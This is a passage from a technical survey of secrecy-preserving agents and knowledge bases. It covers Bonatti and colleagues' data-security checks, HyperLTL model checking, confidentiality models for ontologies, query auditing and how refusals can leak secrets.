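Facts outside the actual store no longer matter. The whole store supports, within itself, whatever the tracker concludes from it, so every finite store contains a smallest supporting set. Step 2 therefore holds for any inference relation. In the counterexample, low fuel now counts as a cause because "centre closed" is not in the store. A correct overestimate has to cover it, so the tank refuses. The designer has to consider more cases, since what counts as a cause depends on which stores the tracker might have after the answer.

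This repair assumes at step 3 that an answer never makes the tracker delete anything. If nothing is deleted, the new store contains the old one. The old store would then lie between any cause containing only old facts and the new store, so the tracker would have concluded the secret before the answer. This argument fails if facts can be deleted. Suppose the tracker's store already contains "low fuel" and "centre closed". The tank says that the centre has reopened, and the tracker deletes the outdated fact. The tracker now infers the location from the fuel level it already knew, and a check that looks for causes among the new facts lets the answer through.

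## What the check costs in computation and withheld answers

A designer would like to verify once, before deploying the tank, that none of its answers will ever reveal a secret. This requires predicting what the tank's program will send, which no general method can do, even if the designer knows everything about the tracker.

### Why no method can verify every agent in advance

Bonatti and colleagues prove this for agents built with IMPACT, their platform for turning existing software into agents. An IMPACT agent follows rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action". They use these rules to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite list of instructions. An instruction $(s, v, v', s', m)$ applies when the machine is in state $s$ and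 its head reads $v$. The machine then writes $v'$ over $v$, changes to state $s'$, and moves its head left or right according to $m$. No procedure can determine for every Turing machine whether it will ever halt, which is a classic result.

We can turn any Turing machine into an agent in three steps:

1. Store the machine's tape, head position and state in the agent's data.
2. For each instruction, add a rule that carries it out when the state is $s$ and the symbol is $v$.
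3. For each final state, add a rule that sends a secret to *b*.

This agent sends the secret if and only if the machine halts. A procedure that could decide, for every agent, whether it will ever send a secret would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists.

Verifying surface security in advance is therefore undecidable, even though surface security ignores everything the receiver might infer. The same proof works for data security, because the two criteria coincide if *b* only stores what *a* tells it. Verifying in advance that an agent will always pass the approximate check is also undecidable. To prove the same for action security, we can replace the rule that sends the secret with one that carries out a forbidden action.

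The construction needs only a data structure that can grow while the program runs, which any modern programming language provides. The proof rules out any method that gives the right verdict on all agents. A designer can still verify some agents, such as one that is secure because it has no rule for sending anything.

A run-time check avoids the problem of predicting the tank's program, because it inspects each answer after the program produces it and before the tank sends it. The only part of the tank's behavior that matters is its past, which is on record. But the exact criterion also refers to the tracker's possible histories, and the tracker may be an equally unpredictable program. The run-time check therefore still needs a description of the tracker that the tank can evaluate.

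### Rules for what the tracker may know

Bonatti and colleagues provide a language of rules for writing such descriptions. Their example uses the version of the fuel report in which the tracker needs both the region and the fuel level.

| What the rules describe | Rules in the tank example |
|---|---|
| What others may have told the tracker | Any other agent may have told it the tank's past or current region and fuel level. The tank itself may have told it a fuel level. |
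| What the tracker may store | It may store anything that anyone has told it, for any length of time. |
| What the tracker may infer | It may infer the tank's current location from the region and a low fuel level, both for the same moment within the last 10 minutes. |
| What is secret | The tank's current location is secret. Its earlier locations are not. |

The 10-minute limit comes from the assumption that a tank stays at the support centre only briefly. The other rules are pessimistic because the tank knows little about the tracker. A designer who knew more could add rules, for example that the tracker deletes facts after 30 minutes or ignores messages from a certain agent.

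A program compiles these rules into a table by working backwards from each secret. To infer the current location, the tracker must have stored a low fuel level and a region for some moment $T$ in the last 10 minutes. To have stored them, it must have received them from someone. The region can come from any other agent, and the tank has no way to exclude that. The fuel level can come from three places:

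- *Another agent.* The tank's answers play no part in this, so it adds nothing to the tank's table.
- *An answer that the tank has deleted from its log.* The tank keeps its answers for an hour. Anything older contains a fuel level at least an hour old, which is useless for the inference.
- *An answer in the tank's log.* This possibility remains.

The finished table has a single entry: the tracker may infer the current location if the log contains an answer to the tracker that reports low fuel at a time $T$ with

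$$T \ge \text{now} - 10.$$

Before the tank answers, the run-time check temporarily adds the answer to the log and evaluates each entry in the table. If an entry's condition holds and its match includes the new answer, the check lists the corresponding secret. The check ignores an entry that matches only old answers, because the new answer did not cause that exposure. It then removes the answer from the log, and the tank sends the answer only if the list is empty.

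### Fuel levels that are 11 and 7 minutes old

The designer can use the same table for a static check, which is run before deployment. Nobody can compute everything an arbitrary program will send, so the designer writes further rules that overestimate it. The check then looks for table entries that some permitted answer could satisfy.

Suppose the tank discloses only fuel levels that are at least 11 minutes old. An answer could expose the location only if its time $T$ satisfied both

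$$T \le \text{now} - 11 \qquad \text{and} \qquad T \ge \text{now} - 10,$$

which is impossible. The static check removes the entry, the table is empty, and the tank needs no further checks of these answers.

Suppose the tank may also disclose fuel levels that are only 7 minutes old. The first condition becomes $T \le \text{now} - 7$, and any time between 10 and 7 minutes ago satisfies both conditions. The static check flags the service because the tank might indirectly disclose its location.

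The certificate in the first case is only as reliable as the rules, and these rules are incomplete. In the earlier example of the moving tank, the tracker worked out the current location from an old position, a speed and a bearing. A report that fuel was low 11 minutes ago, together with the region, places the tank at a known support centre at that time. If the command centre then gives the tank's speed and bearing, both constant since that moment, the tracker can calculate where the tank is now. If the tracker already has the speed and bearing, it can do so once it receives the tank's report. The static check cannot find this leak because the rules contain neither the inference nor messages about speed and bearing.

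An even simpler omission would defeat the run-time check. None of the example's rules covers a message in which the tank tells the tracker its current location. If the tank's program could send such a message, the check would find no matching entry in the table and let the secret through. The rules are correct only if the tank never sends one. A designer has to write a rule for every kind of answer the tank can give, because the check allows any answer the rules don't cover.

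### When the run-time check is fast

The run-time check takes polynomial time in the size of the log and the table if there is a fixed limit on the number of variables in each condition. The limit matters because the number of combinations to check can grow exponentially with the number of variables. If a condition has $k$ variables and each can take $n$ values, a brute-force search tries up to $n^k$ combinations, which is polynomial in $n$ only if $k$ is fixed.

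Bonatti and colleagues think most practical applications meet this requirement, since conditions rarely need more than about 100 variables. The theorem then applies, but the check can still be slow, because 100 variables with only two values each already allow about $10^{30}$ combinations. The tank's condition is much easier to check than one would expect for seven variables, because the check has to search the log for only one of them, the answer about fuel. That answer fixes some of the others, and the rest are easy to choose.

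A designer can also make the check faster by keeping a shorter log. This usually makes the description of the tracker worse, because the rules must then allow for every answer the tank might have deleted. Deleting answers after an hour has no drawback for the tank here, since the inference needs a fuel level from the last 10 minutes.

In their conclusion, Bonatti and colleagues call their algorithms sound and complete, meaning that the run-time algorithm computes exactly the overestimate that the rules define. As a test of data security, however, the check is only conditionally sound, and it isn't complete. They support their claims with proofs and worked examples but don't report running times or how many harmless answers the check withholds, so both remain unknown for a working system.

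### Harmless answers that the cheaper checks refuse

The two-sided check in the previous section passes an answer if the underestimate $U$ contains every secret in the overestimate $W$. The compact check leaves $U$ empty, which is still safe, so the tank may answer only if $W$ is empty too. The tank then doesn't have to compute or store a second estimate, or compare the two. Any answer that passes the compact check would also pass the full one.

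The reverse is false, as the list of soldiers shows. When the tank knew that the tracker already had the list, both $U$ and $W$ contained it, and the full check let the tank send it again. In the compact version, $U$ is empty while $W$ still contains the list, so the tank refuses to send it even though the tracker already has it. Under both checks, the tank isn't held responsible for secrets that other agents reveal.

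The rule language supports only compact approximations, so the algorithms for the static and run-time checks cannot approve the soldier list either, however much the designer knows about the tracker. *Secure Agents* defines the more permissive two-sided check and states a theorem about it, but gives no algorithm for it.

To compare such losses, Bonatti and colleagues introduce an ordering in which one history can be more cooperative than another. For example, a command centre that replies to a request for a safe route with a single waypoint is less cooperative than one that sends the whole route. They leave the definition of the ordering to each application. The ordering can rank two ways of answering, but it doesn't measure how much the client loses.

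Static checks reject more than run-time checks because they cover everything the agent might send. In the proof that the two differ, the agent sends only empty answers and so can never leak anything. But the designer's overestimate of its behaviour includes a history in which it sends a secret, so the static check rejects the agent.

The fuel service gives a more practical case. When the tank may disclose 7-minute-old fuel levels, the static check rejects the service as a whole. The run-time check blocks a 7-minute-old answer only if it reports *low* fuel, and it allows the tank to report a full tank of the same age. (This leaves aside what the tracker might learn from a refusal.)

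A designer can combine the static and run-time checks. The static check first removes the entries that no permitted answer could satisfy, and the run-time check then evaluates the rest. With the 11-minute rule, no entries remain, so the designer can switch the run-time check off. With the 7-minute rule, the only entry remains, so the combination saves no computation. In a larger table, the static check might remove some entries and leave others. The combination lets the tank answer more often than a static check alone, because when a request arrives, the run-time check can still allow a service that the static check found might leak.

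Unlike a pure run-time check, the combined check works only if the designer has predicted the tank's behaviour correctly. If the designer wrongly believes that the tank never sends recent fuel levels, the combined check deletes the one entry that would have caught them.

### Systems small enough to verify completely

The halting argument applies only if an agent's storage can grow without limit. If the agents in a system together have finitely many states, and a designer has a complete model of them, a program can check every possible future. This method, called model checking, can cover what one agent knows about what another doesn't know.

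Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *Multiplayer Games With Incomplete Information for Hyperproperty Verification*, express such knowledge in HyperLTL, a logic that can compare different runs of a system and can therefore state the strict notion of knowledge directly. Write $\pi \sim_i \pi'$ if agent $i$ cannot tell the runs $\pi$ and $\pi'$ apart, and $\psi[\pi]$ if $\psi$ holds on $\pi$. Then the claim that on some run agent $i$ knows that agent $j$ doesn't know whether $\psi$ holds becomes

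$$\exists \pi_1 \forall \pi_2 \exists \pi_3 \exists \pi_4.\;\; \pi_1 \sim_i \pi_2 \rightarrow \big(\pi_2 \sim_j \pi_3 \wedge \pi_2 \sim_j \pi_4 \wedge \psi[\pi_3] \wedge \neg\psi[\pi_4]\big).$$

Let $i$ be the tank, $j$ the tracker and $\psi$ the claim that the tank visits the support centre. For every run $\pi_2$ that the tank considers possible, there must be two runs that the tracker can't distinguish from $\pi_2$, one with a visit and one without.

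A designer who wants a guarantee would ask for this on *every* run. The tank knows something on every run exactly when it is true on every run, so in that case we can drop $\pi_1$ from the formula and require only that for every $\pi_2$ there are suitable runs $\pi_3$ and $\pi_4$.

This criterion differs from data security because it concerns what the tracker knows in the strict sense rather than what it concludes. It also covers a whole run rather than what one answer added, so it can fail because of what the command centre says, as the naive rule can.

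Exact methods for HyperLTL need rapidly more computation with each alternation, a change from $\exists$ to $\forall$ or back. A less computationally demanding method treats verification as a game. For a formula of the form $\forall \pi_1 \exists \pi_2$, a refuter builds $\pi_1$ one step at a time, and a verifier builds $\pi_2$ in response. If the verifier has a strategy that always makes the rest of the formula true, the formula holds.

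The game can approve a false claim when the order is $\exists \pi_1 \forall \pi_2$. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) gives the example of a system with a switch that can be on or off at each step. The claim is that some run $\pi_1$ exists such that, for every run $\pi_2$, $\pi_1$ has the switch on at step three exactly when $\pi_2$ has it on at step two. This is false, because $\pi_1$ has to be fixed first and $\pi_2$ can then have the switch on or off at step two. But a verifier who builds $\pi_1$ step by step can watch step two of $\pi_2$ and copy it at step three, and so wins the game.

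Beutner and Finkbeiner solve this by giving each run in the formula its own player, who sees only that run and the runs earlier in the formula. In the switch example, the player who builds $\pi_1$ can no longer see $\pi_2$ and loses. They prove that if the players of the $\exists$ runs can win together, the formula is true. Games between several players with different information are undecidable in general, but this game is decidable because each player sees everything that the earlier players see.

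The new game is sound but not complete. A player builds a run step by step and can't see how the other runs will continue, although the formula allows $\pi_2$ to depend on the whole of $\pi_1$. The game therefore can't confirm a true claim that $\pi_2$ predicts the next step of $\pi_1$ infinitely often. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that the game is complete for formulas of the form $\exists^*\forall^*$, in which all the $\exists$ quantifiers come first. By testing the negation, it can also decide $\forall^*\exists^*$ formulas, which include the guarantee about the tracker on every run. The formula about what the tank knows on some run has two alternations, so the game may fail to confirm it even if it is true. Giving the players hints about the future can help, and Beutner and Finkbeiner conjecture that suitable hints are always enough. They report no experiments with the new game.

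*AutoHyper* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2023) presents an exact model checker that is complete for any number of alternations, but it has to list the system's states explicitly. *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) improves on it and illustrates the problem with a program that repeatedly lowers an internal number and compares it with a secret three-bit PIN. The program is secure if, for every run, there is another run with a different PIN and the same public result. If the number can start at any value, the last bit of the result is 0 exactly when the PIN is 001, so a last bit of 0 reveals the PIN. If the number always starts below the PIN, the program is secure.

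This PIN has only eight possible values, but the leaky version has 9,342 states when they are listed explicitly. *OmegaHyper* reduces this to 731 by handling some variables symbolically. Pacheco ran it on 120 benchmarks, and it decided 22 that neither of the two earlier explicit-state tools could. Only two of the 120 have more than one alternation, so the benchmarks hardly test formulas like the one about what the tank knows.

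## Missing background knowledge and what a refusal reveals

The tank's rules about the tracker protect its secrets only if the rules are correct, and the same is true of the models used in model checking. An approximation is correct if it errs only on the safe side. But whether an error is safe depends on facts about the tracker, and the designer is approximating because she lacks those facts.

### How an agent could know that its approximation is correct

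One approximation is certain to be correct, but it forbids every answer. It assumes that the tracker may have any fact in its store, may infer any secret from any answer, and cannot be counted on to have any secret already. For the tank to answer at all, the designer has to narrow the approximation by making claims about the tracker, any of which may be false.

| Claim about the tracker | What the tank may then tell it | How the claim could be false |
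|---|---|---|
| It changes its beliefs only by the rules of probability. | Still nothing informative, because the tank's list covers every possible location | Its program jumps to conclusions. |
| It can infer the location only from a region and a low fuel level. | Speeds, bearings and old positions | It can calculate where a steadily moving tank must be now. |
| It can do this only with a fuel level from the last 10 minutes. | Older fuel levels as well | It learns that the tank has broken down at the support centre. |

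To support the claim about regions and fuel levels, the designer might read the tracker's source code. But this helps only if the tracker still runs that code and nobody draws further conclusions from its output by hand. The tracker's owner could assure her of both, but then she has to trust that he is honest and knows what his staff do. Each piece of evidence supports the claim only if another claim is true, and that claim needs evidence too. This continues until the designer accepts some claim without checking it further, or goes back to the approximation that forbids everything.

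Engineers normally accept a claim at some point, and experience often exposes their mistakes. Here, experience exposes rules that are too cautious, because clients complain when the tank refuses harmless requests. But if the rules are too permissive, the tracker infers a secret without the tank finding out, since the tank can't see the tracker's conclusions. A designer who corrects only the errors she hears about will therefore tend to loosen the rules.

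### Attacks that use knowledge from outside the answers

Bonatti returned to the problem of missing background knowledge ten years after the article on secure agents. Bonatti and Sauro, in *A Confidentiality Model for Ontologies* (2013), study knowledge bases, which are collections of logical statements from which a program can derive others. Each user sees only a part, called a view. The most popular criterion at the time was that no secret may follow logically from the view:

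$$Cn(\text{view}) \cap S = \varnothing,$$

where $S$ is the set of secrets and $Cn$ gives all the logical consequences of a set of statements. Bonatti and Sauro call this the simple confidentiality model. It is stricter than surface security because it takes into account what follows from the visible statements. But it ignores everything that the user knows from elsewhere, and they describe three attacks that exploit this.

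**Facts about the world.** A hospital wants to hide that John is a cancer patient. The view contains John's social security number, the same number for "user123", and the statement that user123 is a cancer patient. These three statements alone don't imply the secret, but everyone knows that a social security number belongs to only one person, so anyone who sees the view can infer that John is user123 and therefore a cancer patient.

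**Facts about the knowledge base.** A company lists its employees and their departments, and it wants to hide who works in a department with classified projects. It removes exactly those assignments from the view. A user who knows that the full list gives every employee a department can identify the hidden employees by looking for those without one.

**Words that the knowledge base does not use.** An attacker can use such words against a system that answers queries and reveals as much as the criterion allows. Suppose the secret is that all members of unit 7 are intelligence officers. The attacker invents the word "blorp" and asks whether all members of unit 7 who are blorps are intelligence officers. The criterion allows the system to answer "yes", because some members might not be blorps and so the answer does not entail the secret. But the knowledge base contains nothing about blorps, so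 the system could derive this answer only from the secret. Rejecting unfamiliar words reveals the system's vocabulary and does not stop the attack, since any familiar word unrelated to the secret also works.

The last two attacks assume that the attacker knows how the system decides what to hide. This assumption is standard in security, where Kerckhoffs's principle requires a system to remain safe when its method is public.

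### A criterion that includes what the user knows

Bonatti and Sauro's stronger criterion represents the user's outside knowledge explicitly. $BK$ contains the facts that the user knows about the world, such as the rule about social security numbers. $PKB$ is the set of knowledge bases that the user considers possible. Let $f$ be the filter that turns a knowledge base into a view. The filter is secure for the actual knowledge base $KB$ if, for every secret $s$, there is a $K$ in $PKB$ such that

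$$f(K) = f(KB) \qquad \text{and} \qquad s \notin Cn(K \cup BK).$$

In other words, for each secret, some knowledge base that doesn't give the secret away would have produced the same view. The company's filter fails this test because every possible employee list produces a different view, so the user can work out the list from the view.

To meet the criterion, Bonatti and Sauro use a procedure called a censor. It goes through every statement the knowledge base might contain and checks whether a secret would be revealed if the user learned that the statement follows from the knowledge base, or if the user learned that it doesn't. If either would reveal a secret, the censor leaves the statement out, whatever the knowledge base really contains.

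Suppose the company has three departments, and membership of department 3 is secret. Ada works in 1, Ben in 2 and Carla in 3. The old filter shows that all three are employees and assigns Ada and Ben to their departments, which reveals that Carla is in 3. The order in which the censor considers the facts determines what it hides. If it considers the list of employees first, it publishes all three names and puts Ada in department 1. Ben and Carla are not in 1, so learning that either is not in 2 would reveal that this person is in 3. The censor therefore withholds whether either works in 2, and the user can't tell which of them is in 3. If it considers the departments first, it publishes that Ben works in 2, but then it can't list Carla as an employee.

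Designers rarely know exactly what a user knows. Bonatti and Sauro prove that it is safe to overestimate this knowledge, by adding facts to $BK$ or removing possibilities from $PKB$. Their criterion depends on what the user can conclude in the end, so assuming more knowledge never makes the filter more permissive. Under data security, by contrast, the tank could tell an all-knowing tracker anything. If the designer assumes that the user already knows a secret, however, no view passes Bonatti and Sauro's criterion, a limit it shares with the tank's most cautious approximation.

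The time needed to compute a secure view depends on how the designer describes the user's knowledge. Bonatti and Sauro use rules of the form "if the knowledge base entails these statements, it also entails at least one of those". They prove that a secure view can be constructed in polynomial time if the underlying logic is tractable, each rule has at most one conclusion and a bounded number of variables, and the user considers it possible that the knowledge base contains the rules' conclusions as well as its actual statements. If the user knows instead that nothing outside the actual statements is possible, or if the rules have several conclusions, the problem becomes complete for $P^{NP}$, the class of problems that a program could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP problems. For example, the rule that every employee works in department 1, 2 or 3 has three conclusions.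 A designer can replace it with a stronger rule that has only one. The resulting view is still secure because the stronger rule overestimates what the user knows, but the view may hide more.

The designer can't tell from any of this whether she has included enough. Bonatti and Sauro advise her to include as many relevant facts as possible, such as the constraints that the data satisfy and the public sources on the subject. They also suggest extracting rules from the knowledge base automatically. Extraction might have found the rule that every employee has a department, but it can't find what a user has heard from a colleague.

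Tao, Slutzki and Honavar, in *A Conceptual Framework for Secrecy-preserving Reasoning in Knowledge Bases*, avoid the attacks by making assumptions. The designer has to put all relevant background knowledge into the knowledge base, including the rule about social security numbers. The vocabulary is public, and queries that use other words are illegal. Their formalism can't express a user's knowledge that a list is complete. The first assumption still leaves the designer to find out what is relevant. The second doesn't cover attacks that use a familiar but unrelated word. The last reply is the weakest, because a user can know that the company's list is complete whether or not the system can express this.

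### What later security proofs left out

Some later methods went back to the simple criterion, and their designers proved that the methods met it. Bonatti argues in *A False Sense of Security* (2022, summarised for a conference in 2023) that such rigorous proofs can mislead potential users.

He names three vulnerable methods that use the simple criterion: those of Cuenca Grau and co-workers (2015), of Lembo, Rosati and Savo (2019), and of Cuenca Grau and Kostylev (2019). He finds a different fault in the methods of Benedikt, Cuenca Grau and Kostylev (2018) and of Cima and co-workers (2020). These do require that the visible behaviour could have come from a knowledge base without secrets. But they leave out what attackers know about the knowledge base itself, such as that every employee has a department, and attackers can use its structure to reconstruct the hidden facts.

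The proofs for the simple criterion show that no secret follows from the visible statements, which is also true of the company's view. Bonatti does not claim that the proofs contain mistakes, but he objects that they establish confidentiality only if the attacker doesn't know the protection algorithm, or at least doesn't know the general rules in the knowledge base. He says the papers don't state this assumption and that it is typically false in practice. The mapping from knowledge bases to views often gives each knowledge base a different view, so an attacker who knows the mapping can reverse it.

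Bonatti is defending his own criterion against its competitors, but the company example is enough to confirm the general objection. His criterion also guarantees safety only if $BK$ and $PKB$ include at least what the user actually knows. Its advantage is that designers must write this assumption down, so others can challenge it.

### Public knowledge as part of the problem

Cima, Lembo, Rosati and Savo, who had proposed the 2020 method that Bonatti criticises, wrote *Assessing the Exposure to Public Knowledge in Policy-Protected Description Logic Ontologies*, a 2025 conference paper, with a fifth author. The paper cites Bonatti and Sauro and calls their framework incomparable with its own, but it doesn't cite the 2022 article or answer its criticism. It does make some of the attacker's knowledge explicit, by dividing the problem into a knowledge base, its public portion and a policy.

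A policy consists of rules about what the user may know. In their example, a knowledge base records which patients have which gene variants. One rule is

$$\forall p, v\; \big(K\,\text{hasVariant}(p,v) \rightarrow K\,\text{consentToShare}(p,v)\big),$$

where $K$ stands for "the user knows". If the user knows that a patient has a variant, the user must also know that the patient has consented to share this. Another rule says that the user must never know that a patient has a sensitive variant, with or without consent. Ann has a variant linked to cystic fibrosis, which is sensitive. Sam has a harmless variant, and both have given their consent.

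A *secure view* is a set of statements that follow from the knowledge base and, together with the public knowledge, satisfy the policy. A *leakage* exists if the public knowledge entails something that violates the policy in a way no further true disclosure could repair. For example, if a user knows Sam's variant but not his consent, the system can repair the violation by disclosing the consent, but no true disclosure can repair the violation if Ann's variant becomes public.

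Cima and colleagues prove that there is a leakage exactly when there is no secure view. To test for one, a program starts from the public knowledge, adds everything that the policy requires the user to know as well, and repeats this until nothing changes. There is a leakage if the result contains something that the knowledge base does not entail. They measure how the difficulty grows with the number of facts when the policy and the general rules stay fixed. The results for plain databases and for DL-Lite, a simple logic designed for large amounts of data, are the same:

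| Kind of policy | Is there a leakage? | Is there a secure view consisting of plain facts? |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy of the kind they study | PTIME-complete | NP-complete |
| Required disclosures never take the form "there is some ..." | PTIME-complete | PTIME-complete |
| No rule can trigger itself, directly or through others | In AC⁰ | NP-complete |
| Both restrictions | In AC⁰ | In AC⁰ |

An ordinary database query can solve the problems in AC⁰. A secure view of plain facts can be harder to find because the system may have to choose among facts, and a choice that satisfies one rule may violate another. Sometimes no such view exists, but a vaguer statement would satisfy the policy. For example, a policy may require the system to disclose that a patient takes part in *some* research trial but forbid it to name the trial.

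These algorithms take the public knowledge as given and assume that all of it follows from the knowledge base. They can compute what a known breach has exposed, but not what the user has learned from other sources. The criterion also shares a fault with the naive rule for agents. Once Ann's variant is public, no view is secure, so the system may not disclose even Sam's harmless variant, although doing so would reveal nothing more about Ann. Data security would allow this disclosure because it exposes no further secret. Cima and colleagues suggest views that tolerate earlier leaks as a topic for future work.

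### How a refusal gives a secret away

So far, the danger has come from an agent's answers. An agent that refuses only dangerous questions also reveals something, because the refusal shows that the answer would have been dangerous.

Suppose a database contains three real numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and an auditor refuses any query whose answer would let the user work out one of them exactly. The user asks for the largest of the three and gets the answer 5. Answering is safe because any of the three could be the 5. The user then asks for the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

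- If the true answer is 5, it is safe. Either $x_1$ or $x_2$ could be the 5, and $x_3$ could be any number up to 5.
- If the true answer is less than 5, it reveals that $x_3 = 5$, so the auditor refuses.

The auditor refuses only in the second case. A user who knows the auditor's rule therefore learns from the refusal that $x_3 = 5$, the fact the refusal was meant to protect.

*Query Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives an example by Kobbi Nissim in which a refusal reveals private values when combined with a later answer. Three values lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor tries to keep the user from narrowing any of them down to a range of about one unit. The user asks for $d_1 + d_2$, and the auditor refuses. It would have answered if the sum were in the middle of the range, so the user can infer that both values are at most 1 or both are at least 99. The user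 then asks for $d_2 + d_3$. The auditor considers only its past answers, not its refusal, and replies 50. This means $d_2$ can't be 99 or more, so $d_1$ and $d_2$ are between 0 and 1 and $d_3$ is between 49 and 50, and the user now knows all three values to within one unit.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes a remedy in which the auditor uses only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, not the data itself, to decide whether to answer. The user has the same information, so she could *simulate* the auditor by making the same decision herself, and she learns nothing from a refusal. For the same reason, Anne's announcement in the card game had to be safe for every card that Cath might hold.

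After answering that the largest of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ is 5, an auditor of this kind must always refuse to give the larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$, because an answer below 5 would reveal that $x_3$ is 5. It refuses even when the answer is 5, which would not reveal $x_3$. If the three numbers are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the refusal is unnecessary two times in three.

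The loss can be much greater. Suppose a command centre wants to protect the fuel status of each of its 40 tanks, and someone asks how many are low on fuel. An answer of 0 or 40 would reveal the status of every tank. Even if both answers are extremely unlikely, the auditor has to refuse, because it is not allowed to check whether either is true. The same applies to a count over any group of tanks, so the auditor can never answer such a question. Shmatikov presents this difficulty with yes-or-no data as a reason for auditors to look at the actual values, but an auditor that does so can leak information through its refusals.

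Simulatable auditing also doesn't solve the problem of missing background knowledge. It prevents the *decision* from revealing anything about the data, but whether the answers are safe still depends on what the user knows. A user who has heard elsewhere that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both below 5 learns $x_3$ from the first answer.

### Refusing, lying and answering "unknown"

Research on *controlled query evaluation* studies how a database can answer questions without revealing secrets. Besides refusing to answer, the system can deliberately return a false answer or report a known answer as unknown.

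A system that refuses openly must decide whether to refuse without considering the true answer. If either "yes" or "no" would reveal a secret given what the user already knows, it must refuse whichever answer is true. The answers it gives are all true, but it withholds many harmless ones.

A system that lies never has to show that it is protecting something. When asked about a secret, it can say "no" whether or not the secret is true, so the reply carries no information. But its users will act on false statements, and it has to keep its later answers consistent with its lies. Lying also fails if the user already knows that one of several secrets is true. Suppose the tracker knows that the tank is at either the northern or the southern support centre, and both locations are on the tank's list of secrets. If the tracker asks whether the tank is at the northern centre, it will conclude from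 "yes" that the tank is there and from "no" that it is at the southern one. One of these conclusions is false, but even a false conclusion counts as a violation under the definition of data security as written. The tank can avoid both by refusing to answer whichever centre it is at. Bonatti and Sauro mention this weakness of earlier methods that use lies, and note that their own filter doesn't share it.

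Tao and colleagues instead have the knowledge base answer "unknown" whenever the true answer would endanger a secret. Their knowledge bases aren't assumed to contain every relevant fact, so "unknown" is also the normal reply when they can't answer a question, and the user can't tell the two cases apart. To protect the statement "$\alpha$ and $\beta$", the system can answer "unknown" for $\alpha$ and still confirm $\beta$. Finding the smallest set of statements to protect is NP-hard, so Tao and colleagues settle for a set from which they can't remove any one statement without endangering a secret.

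Whether such a reply is a lie depends on what "unknown" means. If the user takes it to mean that the knowledge base can't derive the answer, the reply is false whenever the system uses it to protect a secret. Tao and colleagues call the reply feigning ignorance without lying. Bonatti and Sauro's filter similarly leaves out statements without marking the gaps, but they classify this as technically a lie.

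Pretending not to know also works only where ignorance is believable. A hospital may not know whether a patient has ever smoked, but a tank with a working gauge can report its fuel level. If it replies "unknown" only when its fuel is low, the reply reveals that the fuel is low. The company's missing department was a similar case, because the user knew that the company had this information.

Tao and colleagues also allow for users who share answers. A communication graph shows who shares with whom, and the system keeps secrets from each user even if that user combines all the answers they can receive. If the tank knew that the command centre shared its answers with the tracker, it would have to treat any answer to the command centre as one the tracker could also receive. But the designer has to know the graph in advance, and a link missing from it, like other missing background knowledge,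 may cause a leak.

### Refusals in *Secure Agents*

The model in *Secure Agents* has no separate message type for refusals. The tank can refuse by sending an answer that contains no facts, or by sending nothing.

The definition of data security also applies to empty answers. Suppose the tracker knows the tank's region and asks for its fuel level, and the tank sends an empty answer. If the tracker takes this as a sign of low fuel, it can infer the tank's location, a secret it could not infer before, so the refusal is not data secure. In the proof that compares static and run-time checks, Bonatti and colleagues treat an agent that sends only empty answers as one that never leaks. This is right if the receiver stores only the contents of answers, but not if it records which questions the agent declined.

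The definition of data security covers only the answers that the tank sends, not its silence. Suppose the tank normally replies within a second. If a second passes without a reply, a tracker with a clock may conclude that the fuel is low and then infer the location. The tank still counts as data secure, even though its silence revealed the secret, because no answer did.

The example rules do not cover what the tracker may infer from either kind of refusal, so the check lets the tank report that it has plenty of fuel but blocks the report if fuel is low. As with the auditor and the largest number, the tank refuses exactly when the dangerous answer is true. A tracker that knows this rule learns from each refusal that the fuel is low, and if it also knows the region, it can infer the location, which is the secret the check was designed to protect.

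This is consistent with the theorem that a correct approximation guarantees data security, because to be correct, an approximation must also cover what the tracker stores after an empty answer. The example rules are incorrect for a tracker that reasons about refusals, and the check would not reveal this.

A designer could add a rule that the tracker may infer low fuel from a refusal. But then the check would block both the report of low fuel and the refusal, so the tank would have to stay silent, and a tracker with a clock can interpret silence as easily. It is better to make the decision independent of the fuel level, as in simulatable auditing. The tank would refuse every question about its fuel in the last 10 minutes, however much it had. The 11-minute rule from the earlier example already works this way, because it depends only on the age of the information. Refusals and silence then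 carry no information about the fuel level. But if fuel is low in one case out of ten, the tank withholds nine harmless reports for each dangerous one.

Even this protects the tank only from a tracker that interprets refusals correctly. A tracker that took every refusal as a sign of low fuel would still infer a location, and would sometimes be right. To rule that out, the designer needs another claim about how the tracker reasons.

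## Relying on the agent's most plausible view of the other

A designer who can't prove such a claim may still have a good idea of how the tracker reasons and what it has heard. Krümpelmann and Kern-Isberner's criterion uses this kind of idea, letting the answering agent rely on whatever it finds most plausible about the receiver. It drops the requirement that every error be on the safe side, which the bounds in *Secure Agents* must meet to be correct.

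### Secrets that an agent checks in its own view

In their model, an agent's state $E$ contains its beliefs about the world, its secrets, and a view of each other agent. The view of *b*, written $V_b(E)$, contains the information the agent thinks *b* can reason with. A belief operator, $Bel$, maps a view to the set of sentences that an agent with that view would believe. It plays the same role as the inference relation in *Secure Agents*, except that the answering agent applies it to its own view of *b*, which may differ from what *b* has actually stored.

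A secret is a triple $(\varphi, Bel, b)$ of a sentence, a belief operator and the agent that should not believe the sentence. A state $E$ is *safe* if

$$\varphi \notin Bel(V_b(E)) \quad \text{for every secret } (\varphi, Bel, b) \text{ in } E.$$

The agent needs no further information to test this condition, because its secrets and its view of *b* are both part of its own state.

In each cycle, an agent perceives something, updates its state, chooses an action, and updates its state again to allow for the action's effects. It can't observe how the action changed *b*'s beliefs, so it simulates the change in its view of *b*. An agent is *secrecy-preserving* if it starts in a safe state and every state it can reach through these cycles is safe, whatever it perceives. A tank could meet this definition by trying out each answer on its view of the tracker and sending it only if the location still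 doesn't follow from that view. The words "whatever it perceives" cover every message that others might send to the tank, but not the messages they send to one another.

### Cautious and credulous operators

How well a secret is protected depends on the belief operator. What an agent has heard often fits several descriptions of the world. A cautious operator yields only what is true in all of them, while a credulous operator yields whatever is true in at least one. The credulous operator yields more, so secrets are harder to keep under it.

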